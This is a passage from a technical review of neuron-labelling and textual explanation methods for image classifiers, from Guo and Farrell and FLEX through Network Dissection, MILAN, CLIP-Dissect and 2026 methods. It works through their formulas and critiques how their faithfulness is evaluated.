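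These stories are believable, but nobody checked them against the classifier, for example by covering the sparrow's tail to see whether the prediction changed. The phrase "blue head" in a sentence about a brown sparrow might be faithful to the classifier, if filters for blue heads raised the score, or it might just be a phrase that often goes with blue grosbeaks in the captions.

For phrase localisation, the researchers produced a heatmap for a phrase such as "white head" by adding up the feature maps, each weighted by $p(t\mid f_k)$. They then checked whether the brightest point was close to the labelled position of the body part. This is a fair test of the filters' phrases, because location played no part in assigning them. For the 50 most frequent phrases, the brightest point was within a fifth of the bird's size 38.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% when all phrases had the same weights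 and 12.6% for random positions. With a stricter limit of a tenth of the bird's size, the success rate was only 12.2%, compared with 8.5% for equal weights. The phrases clearly contain some information about what each filter detects, but the improvement over equal weights is modest.

In the retrieval test, a user enters a phrase and gets all the images whose generated explanation contains it. The example results look convincing, but the search found only 30.9% of the images that had the phrase in their human-written captions. A higher figure would not necessarily be better, because people mention features that the classifier doesn't use, and a faithful explanation should leave those out.

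So both measurements concern whether a phrase fits a body part or a photograph. Neither measures faithfulness to a decision.

### Ratings and filter removal in the last version

The last version adds a study with online workers. They saw a filter's top five phrases next to the images that activated it most, and selected the phrases that applied to most or all of the highlighted regions. On average they accepted 80.1% of the phrases, from 93.9% for the first phrase down to 53.2% for the fifth. For explanations of single predictions, the average was 75.8%. At that rate, workers would reject more than one phrase, on average, in a sentence with five. In a separate question, 41.5% preferred the textual explanations to visualisations.

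Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that ratings of a neuron's top images measure only *recall*, the share of activating images that the label fits. Their example is a neuron that is active for dogs and cats but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" is the right label, but "animal" also fits every activating image and gets the same perfect score. When they randomly added false labels to a correct concept until it covered twice as many inputs, recall did not fall for any of the neurons they tested. A phrase like "short beak" could therefore get a high rating for many bird filters without describing any of them well.

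The ratings of predictions have a different limitation, because the workers judged whether a phrase fitted the photograph. They accepted 76.3% of the phrases when the classifier was right and 73.8% when it was wrong. Guo and Farrell take this difference as a sign that the network may learn better features for the classes it gets right. But a faithful explanation of a mistake may have to mention a feature that isn't in the photograph, and workers could reject that phrase even though it describes the network accurately.

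In one experiment in the last version, Guo and Farrell altered the classifier by removing the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time, without retraining. After each removal, they counted how many test images the network still classified correctly. Removing a filter usually changed the count by five images or fewer. The largest losses came from removing some of the least selective filters, whose probability is spread over many phrases. The most selective filter had the phrases "yellow crown", "black throat" and "black cheek patch", which many other filters share, so Guo and Farrell suspect that other filters can take over when such a filter is removed.

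This shows how much each filter matters to overall accuracy, but not whether its label is correct. If the filter labelled "yellow crown" really responded to black throats, removing it would change the accuracy by the same amount. Testing the label would require checking whether removing the filters for "yellow crown" lowers the scores of yellow-crowned species more than those of other birds. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

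## Grad-CAM weights and word co-occurrence: FLEX, 2019

FLEX (Faithful Linguistic Explanations) uses captions to find words for individual feature maps, as Guo and Farrell's method does, and trains an LSTM to write a sentence explaining each prediction, as the 2016 model of Hendricks and colleagues does. Wickramanayake and colleagues wanted the sentence to depend on the features behind the prediction instead of directly on the class label. They therefore used Grad-CAM weights both to choose which feature maps get words and to weight the image features that the LSTM receives.

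### Choosing the important feature maps

For every feature map in a convolutional layer, FLEX computes the Grad-CAM weight $\alpha^c_k$, the average gradient of the predicted class's score. A softmax turns these weights into positive shares that add up to one:

$$\beta^c_k=\frac{e^{\alpha^c_k}}{\sum_m e^{\alpha^c_m}}$$

The program sorts the maps by share and keeps the smallest set whose shares add up to more than 80%. It repeats this for each convolutional layer.

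In the toy classifier with two maps, the weights were 0.5 and −0.25. Their exponentials are 1.65 and 0.78, so the shares are 68% and 32%. The first map alone doesn't reach 80%, so FLEX would keep both, including the one that lowers the score for "cardinal".

The same thing can happen on a larger scale, although the paper doesn't discuss it. The exponential of a small number is close to 1, whether the number is positive or negative. Suppose a layer has 512 maps with weights spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01. Every share is then close to 1/512, so the program takes 409 maps to reach 80%, and about 150 of them have negative weights. Such small weights are plausible because each position in a map has a small effect on the class score. If the toy maps had 14 by 14 positions instead of four, the weights would be about 0.01 and −0.005.

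The selection also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all 512 weights by 1,000 would leave their order unchanged but reduce the selection to about 40 maps. Wickramanayake and colleagues don't report how large the weights were or how many maps passed the threshold.

A short list of maps could also be misleading, because a decision can depend on so many features that no short list accounts for it. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet using only the ten features with the largest final-layer weights for each class. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. With only the remaining features, it was 55.2%. On a task with ten kinds of scene, the model was as accurate with the top ten features as with all of them, but it was almost as accurate with only the rest.

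### One word for each map

FLEX next looks for the noun or adjective that best matches each important map. It uses the Dice score, a standard measure of how much two sets overlap:

$$\text{score}(w,v)=\frac{2\times\text{occur}(w,v)}{\text{count}(w)+\text{count}(v)}$$

Here $\text{count}(w)$ is the number of images with the word $w$ in their captions, $\text{count}(v)$ is the number in which the map $v$ is important, and $\text{occur}(w,v)$ is the number for which both conditions hold. The score is 1 if the word and the map always appear together and 0 if they never do.

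Suppose a map is important in 50 images:

| Word | Images with the word | Images shared with the map | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| belly | 400 | 40 | 80/450 = 0.18 |
| red | 60 | 45 | 90/110 = 0.82 |
| bird | 5,000 | 50 | 100/5,050 = 0.02 |

The map gets the label "red". "Belly" shares nearly as many images with the map as "red" does, but most captions that mention a belly belong to images in which the map is unimportant. "Bird" shares the most images and has the lowest score, because it appears in nearly every caption.

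The three-bird example from the 2018 method shows how this differs from adding up activations. If the map is important for the two birds that activate it, and each phrase is treated as a single word, "yellow head" has a Dice score of 1, "white belly" 0.67 and "black wing" 0.5. The 2018 formula ranked "black wing" above "white belly" because the black wing was in the most strongly activating image. The Dice score reverses this order because the third bird also has a black wing but does not activate the map, which lowers the score for "black wing".

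But the Dice score ignores the difference between activations of 5 and 3, and FLEX keeps only the best word for each map. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019) keep a probability for every phrase in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, the earlier version of Guo and Farrell's paper. Other filters can then be used to determine what an ambiguous filter has detected, which FLEX can't do because it has already dropped the alternatives.

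FLEX also uses single words, whereas Guo and colleagues use adjective-noun pairs. One map might get "white" and another "belly", but these labels don't show whether the belly was white, so the LSTM has to combine the words.

Three more problems with the counts follow from the formula, though Wickramanayake and colleagues don't discuss them. The simplest, which also affects the 2018 method, is that counting cannot separate properties that always appear together. If "crown" occurred in the same 60 captions as "red", both would score 0.82, whether the map responded to the colour or to the shape of the head. A larger dataset would help only if it included red birds without a visible crown, or crowns of other colours.

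Another problem arises if the 80% threshold keeps most maps. Suppose a map is important in 4,800 of 6,000 training images. "Belly" is in the captions of 3,000 images, and the map is important in 2,400 of them, so the word's Dice score is 0.62. "Red" is in the captions of 400 images, and the map is important in all of them, but its score is only 0.15. FLEX would label the map "belly", even though the map is no more likely to be important in images with that word than in images without it. A threshold this loose would therefore tend to give many maps the same common words.

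### Gradient weights and classifier weights

The remaining problem concerns what the Grad-CAM weights measure. In a classifier with average pooling and a linear final layer, such as the toy one, the gradient is the same at every position. It equals the final-layer weight divided by the number of positions:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w^c_k}{Z}\quad\text{and so}\quad\alpha^c_k=\frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

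Selvaraju and colleagues derive this relation to show that Grad-CAM extends an earlier heatmap method, class activation mapping, which uses the final-layer weights directly. The constant $1/Z$ doesn't affect the displayed heatmap, because rescaling the values for display removes it.

The weights of the last layer's maps are therefore the same for every photograph with the same predicted class. Heatmaps still vary between photographs because Grad-CAM multiplies the weights by the maps. FLEX, however, selects maps by their weights alone. If a map responds to red crowns and has a large weight for "cardinal", FLEX will select it even when the cardinal's crown is out of view and the map is all zeros, so that it adds nothing to the score. Guo and Farrell avoid this by multiplying the weight by the activation.

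The word counts would also be less informative. A map would be important either for all the images that the classifier labels "cardinal" or for none of them. Its Dice scores would then show which words are typical of a group of species rather than which words describe the feature. A map selected only for red species could get the label "red" even if it responds to their beaks.

How much this matters depends on the classifier. For CUB, FLEX explains the same kind of network as the 2016 model did. *Compact Bilinear Pooling* (Gao, Beijbom and colleagues, 2015) introduced this network, which multiplies the activations of every pair of maps at each position and sums each pair's products over the whole image. With 512 maps there are about 262,000 sums, which the network compresses to a few thousand. The gradient of a product $A^jA^k$ with respect to $A^j$ is $A^k$, so a map's weight depends on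 the other maps' activations in that photograph and varies between images of the same species.

The other classifier in the paper is a ResNet-50, which has average pooling and a linear final layer, so its Grad-CAM weights at the last convolutional layer are fixed for each class. The weights at earlier layers vary more between images, because the ReLUs between those layers and the score block the gradient at different places in different images.

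### Following the maps down to the first layer

To collect the words behind one prediction, FLEX starts with the $k$ most important maps of the last convolutional layer. For each one, it computes the gradient of the map's activations with respect to the maps one layer down, selects the top $k$ of those maps, and repeats the process until it reaches the first layer. The words of all the selected maps form the set $D_r$, the *decision words*. Later layers are meant to supply nouns such as "ear", and earlier layers are meant to supply details such as texture.

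Wickramanayake and colleagues don't give the value of $k$. With $k=3$, the set of maps the program follows could grow quickly, from 3 in the last layer to as many as 9 in the layer before and 27 in the one before that. The words for the earliest layers are also doubtful. Filters there mostly detect edges and colour contrasts, but some word always gets the highest Dice score, even if the captions contain no suitable word, so an edge detector might be labelled "wing".

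### Training the sentence generator

The sentence generator has the same basic design as the 2016 model, with two stacked LSTMs, and differs mainly in its image features. FLEX takes the features from the layer before the class scores and multiplies each by its gradient weight, with negative weights set to zero. In a classifier with average pooling, the result for each map is the amount it adds to the class score, apart from the constant $1/Z$. This is probably the most direct connection between the classifier and the sentence, because these numbers combine what is in the photograph with how much it counted toward the class score.

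FLEX does not give the generator the class label, but the weighted features may reveal it. Each class has its own pattern of negative weights, so the positions of the zeros can identify the class. The LSTM could learn to recognise the pattern for cardinals and produce a typical cardinal sentence, much as the 2016 model did. Wickramanayake and colleagues don't test for this.

During training, the generator also gets a bonus for relevant words. The relevance of each word in the vocabulary $D$ is the sum of its values for three sets: the decision words $D_r$, the words $D_I$ in the human captions for the image, and the words $D_c$ in the captions for all images of the image's class. A word in a set $S$ gets $-\log(|S|/|D|)$ for that set, so smaller sets give higher values.

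The paper's example is the photograph of a cardinal from the occlusion test. The decision words are "red" and "crown". There are six caption words for the image and eight for the class. With a vocabulary of 800 words and natural logarithms, the values would be:

| Word | Decision words | Captions of this image | Captions of the class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 15.5 |
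| black | 0 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| wing | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Two of the three sets come from people who had no access to the classifier. As a result, "black" scores 9.5 even though it is not a decision word, while a decision word missing from the captions would score only 6.0. The bonus for decision words also shrinks if the tracing step collects many of them, and with 200 it would be only 1.4 each.

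The training objective for a sentence is

$$\sum_t\Big[-\log P(w_t)-\lambda\max_i\big(z_i\,P_i\big)\Big]$$

where $P(w_t)$ is the probability of the next word in the human caption, $P_i$ is the probability of word $i$ in the vocabulary at that step, and $z_i$ is its relevance value. Wickramanayake and colleagues call the second term a *relevance loss*, but training subtracts it, so it acts as a reward. Because of the maximum, only one word at each step receives it. Suppose the generator gives "red" a probability of 0.3 and "black" 0.5. The products are 4.65 and 4.75, so the reward would go to "black".

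The relevance values affect only training. When FLEX explains a new photograph, it draws words from the LSTM's probabilities without checking them against the decision words for that photograph. The sentence can therefore omit a feature that the earlier steps selected or name one that they did not.

### DREL and the main comparison

To measure how well a sentence matches the classifier's decision, and not just human captions, Wickramanayake and colleagues introduced DREL, short for decision relevance:

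$$\text{DREL}=\frac{|O_T\cap G_J|}{|O_T|}$$

$O$ is the set of objects that a Grad-CAM heatmap identifies as responsible for the decision. $O_T$ is the set of words in the human descriptions that refer to those objects, and $G_J$ is the set of words in the generated sentence. For birds, $O$ is the labelled body part closest to the heatmap's brightest point.

In one photograph of a Bohemian waxwing, the heatmap highlighted the throat. FLEX produced "This bird has a black crown, a black bill, and a black throat". The sentence earns DREL credit for mentioning the throat, which neither rival did. The crown and the bill don't affect the score because DREL has no penalty for extra features, so a sentence that listed every body part would score very well.

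The second dataset was MPII, about 25,000 photographs of people doing various activities, with explanations collected by Park and colleagues. It has no object labels, so Wickramanayake and colleagues labelled the objects in 150 images. For these images, $O$ contains all the objects that overlap with the bright regions of the heatmap. They also report BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words a generated sentence shares with human-written ones. The baseline is a version of FLEX with neither the gradient weights nor the relevance loss.

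| Method | DREL, CUB | DREL, MPII | BLEU-4, CUB | BLEU-4, MPII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 17.85 | 16.11 | 30.16 | 19.11 |
| FLEX without relevance loss | 16.48 | 14.13 | – | – |
| Hendricks and colleagues, 2016 | 15.67 | 13.46 | 28.43 | 13.71 |
| Park and colleagues, 2018 | 15.02 | 13.92 | 27.94 | 19.88 |
| Baseline | 13.67 | 13.48 | – | – |

FLEX has the highest DREL on both datasets, but its scores are below 20%, so its sentences contain less than a fifth of the relevant words. This may be partly because people use different words for the same thing. If one caption has "beak" and another has "bill", a sentence with only one of them gets half the credit. FLEX leads the better rival by only about two points on each dataset, and it leads the baseline, which has no information about the decision, by about four points on CUB. The test also depends on Grad-CAM, which FLEX uses and its rivals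 don't.

The gradient weights account for 2.81 points of the improvement over the baseline on CUB, and the relevance loss for 1.37. On MPII, they account for 0.65 and 1.98 points. No version of the experiment removes the decision words while keeping the two sets of caption words, so it is unclear whether the Dice labels and the tracing through the layers contribute anything. The caption words alone might produce the same improvement, since DREL counts only words that people used.

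Wickramanayake and colleagues chose the value of $\lambda$ that gave the best DREL, which may inflate the reported scores slightly. This doesn't change the ranking, because FLEX scored at least 17.02 on CUB and 15.01 on MPII for all five positive values they tried, ahead of both methods it was compared with.

### New species, wrong predictions and body parts

FLEX does not need captions for every class it explains. To test this, Wickramanayake and colleagues trained the generators without images of black terns or American goldfinches, although the image classifier had learned both species. DREL on these two species was 36.72 for FLEX, 32.35 for the 2016 model and 13.79 for the 2018 model. FLEX described a goldfinch as having a yellow belly and breast and white wingbars, while the 2016 model described the same bird as having both a black crown and a white crown.

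The result suggests that the generator can reuse words to describe species without captions. But it covers only two of the 200 species, and FLEX scored about twice as high on them as on the full test set. These two must be easier than average for this measure, so the size of the lead may not carry over to other species.

For wrong predictions, Wickramanayake and colleagues count an explanation as a "correct insight" if the correct and predicted species share every feature in it. FLEX's explanations met this standard for 70.51% of the misclassified images. When the classifier labeled a fox sparrow as a sage thrasher, for example, the explanation included a speckled belly and breast and a short pointy bill, which both species have.

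This is a weak test of why the classifier went wrong. Species that a classifier confuses usually share many features, so a vague sentence about a small bird with a beak would pass. A correct explanation can also fail, such as one that attributes the misclassification of Guo and Farrell's tree sparrow to its long tail, because the tail matched only the wrong species. The paper gives no figure for the rival methods, so it is hard to tell whether 70.51% is high.

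FLEX can also use its word labels to mark body parts. It multiplies a map by its importance, removes the low values, enlarges the result to the photograph's size and labels it with the map's word. At least one of the 15 labelled parts was correct in 88% of CUB images, and all 15 were correct in 35%.

This test checks the Dice labels more directly than DREL does, because the word counts don't use location. It gives some evidence that maps labelled "beak" or "belly" respond to those parts, but Wickramanayake and colleagues don't say how close a highlighted region had to be to the labelled part, or how often random labels would have passed. The test also covers only nouns, so it doesn't check labels such as "red".

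### Building the words into the network

Two years later, the same researchers changed the classifier instead of explaining it after training. *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2021) adds a layer with one filter for each of 398 phrases from the CUB captions. The network, CCNN, learns to activate a filter only when its phrase applies. The phrases are nouns with their adjectives, such as "orange beak", so adjectives are no longer separated from their nouns.

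This paper gives an example of the co-occurrence problem in which most training images with a red leg also had a white patch. In one version of the network, the filter for "red leg" responded to the white patch. To separate such pairs, the full version maps filter outputs and phrases into a shared space, where it compares each image with a *counter-image* that lacks the phrase. Training penalises the network if the phrase is closer to the counter-image's features than to the original image's. These additions raised the share of correct matches between filters and phrases from 78.8% to 84.1%. The counter-images help only if the dataset contains birds with one property but not the other.

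CCNN also measures importance differently. It multiplies each filter's average activation by its final-layer weight, as Guo and Farrell did, so a feature absent from the photograph no longer counts as important. A softmax then converts the results to percentages, such as 87% for "orange beak" and 6% for "black head" in a photograph of a common tern. These percentages differ from the phrases' shares of the class score. For example, two phrases that add 5 and 3 points would get 88% and 12% instead of 62.5% and 37.5%. The softmax may produce nearly equal values in FLEX, but it can exaggerate differences in CCNN because the numbers are larger.

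CCNN's explanation comes from the classifier's own calculation, without a separate sentence generator. But CCNN is a new network that needs captions for training, so it cannot explain an already trained classifier. In their review *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) list FLEX among the post-hoc methods and warn that such explanations "may not reveal the true reasons for the prediction". They consider built-in explanations more faithful, but note that only one of the interpretable networks they reviewed had been tested for faithfulness, and it was not CCNN.

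The FLEX paper suggested that explanations of errors could show where a classifier needs more training images. Wickramanayake, Lee and Hsu applied this idea in *Explanation-based Data Augmentation for Image Classification*. One classifier mistook a young black tern for a white-breasted nuthatch, and only 5 of the 30 training images of black terns showed young birds. Their program, BRACE, finds the features that seem to have caused such errors and searches online collections for images of the correct class that contain them. Adding these images raised a ResNet-34's accuracy on CUB from 85.5% to 87.7%. For ordinary classifiers, BRACE compares image regions highlighted by Grad-CAM rather than using FLEX's sentences, and it uses phrases only with CCNN.

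## Naming single neurons: from Network Dissection to MILAN and later methods

Guo and Farrell's method and FLEX both find words for filters as a step towards explaining a prediction. Other methods only describe neurons, though later work uses the labels from one of them, MILAN, to explain predictions.

### Matching neurons to outlined objects

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested how well each neuron's active regions match the outlines of things that people can name. They merged five image collections into one, called Broden. Most of its images have a label for every pixel, such as "lamp", "leg" or "wood". Its more than a thousand labels form a *concept bank*, a fixed list from which the method has to choose.

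For each neuron $k$, the method first finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the numbers in its feature maps exceed. It then enlarges the feature map for each image $x$ to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is the marked area and $L_c(x)$ is the area that carries label $c$, the score is their *intersection over union*:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

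Suppose a neuron marks 10,000 pixels in the whole dataset, 30,000 pixels have the label "lamp", and 8,000 are in both groups. Together the two groups cover 32,000 pixels, so the score is 8,000 / 32,000 = 0.25. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

This measure always ranks labels in the same order as the Dice score in FLEX, but Network Dissection counts pixels, whereas FLEX counts images. If a neuron is active at a bird's yellow head, its marked area overlaps with the head and not with the black wing, so the wing's presence in the same photograph doesn't raise the score of its label.

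The threshold of 0.04 is lenient when the neuron and the concept mark areas of equal size, which need to share only about 8% of their pixels. It is strict when the concept covers a much larger area than the neuron. Each neuron marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a colour covered 20% of them, even a neuron that responded only to that colour could score at most 0.025 and would never get it as its label.

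Online workers checked the automatic labels by judging whether each one described most of the 15 regions that activated its neuron most. The network was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained on scenes. Among neurons that people had been able to name, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low first-layer figure for automatic labels to the concept bank, which has few suitable labels for the simple patterns in early layers. For one neuron in the fourth layer, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the method chose "crosswalk".

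In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended the concept bank by joining its labels with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every combination would take too long, so their program keeps the ten best formulas found so far, adds one more label to each, and repeats. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average score rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. Network Dissection had labeled one neuron "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The longer formula, which listed pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. The search may still miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out.

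A formula can also make a simple feature hard to recognize. One neuron responds to vertical rails, but Broden has no label for them, so the neuron's formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random list.

### MILAN: descriptions learned from people

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) replaced the concept bank with free text. Its method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), describes neurons with phrases such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

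MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most. In each image, it marks the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. These regions form the *exemplar set* $E$, and the task is to describe what they have in common. Ordinary caption collections were unsuitable because each caption describes a single whole image. Hernandez and colleagues therefore collected about 60,000 descriptions, three for each of some 20,000 neurons. The neurons came from seven networks, including four convolutional classifiers and two convolutional image generators.

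Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the descriptions after passing a short test. They were asked to summarise the highlighted regions in one sentence and warned that the regions might show several different things. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents. The workers often disagreed. Hernandez and colleagues report that the three descriptions of one neuron were "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes".

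Two networks learn from this collection. A captioning network with attention estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for the regions in $E$. An LSTM that receives only text estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest *pointwise mutual information*:

$$\mathrm{MILAN}(E)=\arg\max_d\;\big[\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)\big]$$

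The second term is there because people's descriptions are often accurate but bland. One AlexNet neuron responds to text on screens, for example, and a worker described it simply as "text". Suppose the two candidates have these probabilities:

| Description | $p(d\mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| text | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
| text on screens | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 60 |

A captioner that used only the first column would output "text". But people write "text" for many neurons, so the word does little to distinguish this one. "Text on screens" is 60 times as likely for these regions as for a random neuron, and MILAN ranks it higher. The IDF factor in Guo and Farrell's formula serves a similar purpose.

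In practice, the full second term also penalises ordinary words such as "the" and produces broken sentences. The program therefore multiplies the term by $\lambda=0.2$, which makes the correction much milder, and chooses only among 50 descriptions to which the captioning network gives a high probability. In the example, "text on screens" is 80 times rarer in general than "text", but with $\lambda=0.2$ this favours it by a factor of only $80^{0.2}\approx2.4$. The program would not choose it if its probability given the regions were below about 0.02.

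### Agreement with people

To test MILAN, the researchers trained it on six of the networks and compared its descriptions for the seventh with those people had written. They scored the similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts. The last column shows how well the human descriptions of the same neurons agreed.

| Classifier and training images | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner without second term | MILAN | People with each other |
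|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN has the highest score for every network, and the second term improves it by 0.01 to 0.08. The comparison gives MILAN an advantage, because it learned to write in the style of the descriptions used for scoring, whereas Network Dissection produces single labels and Compositional Explanations produces formulas. MILAN's descriptions also match people's descriptions better than those match each other. This doesn't make MILAN's better, because typical wording can be closer to three differing descriptions than they are to one another.

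Hernandez and colleagues call these comparisons a sanity check, not direct evidence that the tool is useful. Some of MILAN's errors are large. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it omitted cupcakes from its description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

### Auditing and editing networks

The better evidence comes from experiments that used the labels for a практical task. One audited classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet in which all faces are blurred to protect privacy. The researchers searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose", then inspected the neurons by hand. They found 213 neurons that respond to human faces in ordinary classifiers and 142, only a third fewer, in the same designs trained on blurred images. Several of those 142 seemed to respond more strongly to female faces or Asian faces.

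In the other experiment, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to edit a classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes, with the class name written in a corner of half the training images. In the test images the written name was random and usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. The researchers examined 1,024 neurons, and MILAN's descriptions of 300 of them mentioned text, words or letters. They ranked these 300 by how little they mattered on normal images and switched them off in that order. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When they applied the same ranking to all neurons, regardless of description, the gain was less than one point.

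This is close to the test missing from Guo and Farrell's removal experiment. If the label "text" had been wrong for most of these neurons, we would not expect removing them to help specifically with misleading text. However, the gain recovers less than half of the lost accuracy, and choosing the number 13 required the misleading test images. When the number was chosen without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

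### CLIP-Dissect: similarity instead of trained captions

MILAN depends on its 60,000 descriptions, which, according to *CoSy*, limits its use for other kinds of image. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) avoided collecting descriptions by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers in a common space, so a program can measure how well a text fits an image.

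CLIP-Dissect needs a set of images without labels and a concept bank, usually the 20,000 most common English words. It first uses CLIP to compare every image with every word. Then it runs the images through the classifier and records the average of the neuron's feature map for each. Finally, it picks the word whose CLIP scores best match the pattern of activations. Simple correlation-like measures do badly at this, probably because they give too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The method therefore uses a version of MILAN's formula:

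$$\log p(t\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t),\qquad p(t\mid B_k)=\prod_{x\in B_k}p(t\mid x)$$

The set $B_k$ contains the images that most activate neuron $k$, and $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability CLIP gives word $t$ for image $x$. The program estimates $p(t)$ by averaging $p(t\mid B_j)$ over all neurons $j$ in the layer, so a word that fits every neuron's images gets a low score. The final version, SoftWPMI, uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to the lower-ranked ones.

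The final layer of a classifier allows an objective test because each neuron there stands for a known class. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as its concept bank, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95% of the final neurons of a ResNet-50, compared with 15.9% for plain cosine similarity. On a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect was right for 58% of the neurons and Network Dissection for 44%, even though Network Dissection uses labelled pixels. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took CLIP-Dissect four minutes, MILAN 56 minutes and Network Dissection more than four hours.

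These final neurons are the easiest case because each is trained to match one named class. Human evaluators judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons to be a good match 65.5% of the time.

Unlike Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect ignores where in an image a neuron was active, because it averages each feature map and compares whole images. Guo and Farrell's method also ignores location. Oikarinen and Weng name this as CLIP-Dissect's main limitation. The other is that the quality of the labels is limited by how well CLIP handles the subject, and it may handle astronomical images, for example, poorly.

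### Refining a label in a loop: LINE

Two methods from April 2026 address different weaknesses of this approach. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem that the concept bank may not contain the right label.

LINE starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random, and records a score for each. A language model reads this list and proposes a new label. An image generator then makes five pictures of the proposed label, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best three labels, and LINE selects the label with the highest score. For one neuron, the list began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting". On average, the selected label was not in the initial vocabulary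 for 25% of neurons.

The main test asks whether new pictures of a label activate the neuron more than unrelated pictures do. The result is an AUC, the probability that a random picture of the label beats a random unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 100 neurons of each convolutional network, the averages were:

| Classifier and training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
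| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

INVERT is a method that picks labels or logical combinations of them by their AUC on labelled images.

This test favors LINE, which searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron, because it measures almost the same thing with the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also tested how well a neuron's activations on real photographs correlate with how well the label fits each photograph. In this test, LINE led on the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but came second on both scene classifiers to Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops of the top images. All the correlations were below 0.1, so a label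 can evidently pick out images that activate a neuron strongly and still predict very little about its activation on ordinary photographs.

### Subtracting what similar images share

The other method deals with features that occur together. If cats often sit in cartons, many of the top images for a neuron that responds to cartons will show cats, and a method that uses only top images may label the neuron "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) adds images that resemble the top images but hardly activate the neuron. An image of a cat without a carton would then count against the label "cat", just as the third bird's black wing counted against the label "black wing" in the earlier example.

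For each top image $x^+$, the method finds the most similar image $x^-$, as measured by CLIP, whose activation is below the neuron's average. If $\phi$ is the list of numbers that CLIP produces for an image, scaled to length one, the method computes

$$v=\phi(x^+)-\gamma\,\langle\phi(x^+),\phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, and $\gamma$ sets how much to subtract. In a space with only two directions, "carton" and "cat", a photograph of a cat in a carton might be at (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" fits it best. A similar photograph with a cat but no carton is at (0, 1). The inner product is 0.8, and with $\gamma=1$ the result is (0.6, 0), which leaves only "carton". With $\gamma=0.5$ it is (0.6, 0.4), and "carton" still fits best. The method averages these results over the top images, giving more weight to higher activations, and picks the label closest to the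 average.

Bouanani and colleagues measured each neuron's average activation on generated pictures of its label, as a percentage of its maximum on real images. For 200 neurons of a ResNet-50, the average was 34.4% with the new method and 31.1% with CLIP-Dissect. These scores rose to 41.2% and 38.9% when a vision-language model also proposed labels after comparing the two groups of images. On a ResNet-101, the new method scored only about one point higher than CLIP-Dissect. Better candidate labels therefore helped more than the subtraction did, though in one case the subtraction corrected "resort area" to "thatch palm".

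Subtraction can remove too much. In a test on a different kind of network, the similar images for an elephant feature showed other animals. Subtracting what they had in common removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, so the method chose "elephant tree", a plant.

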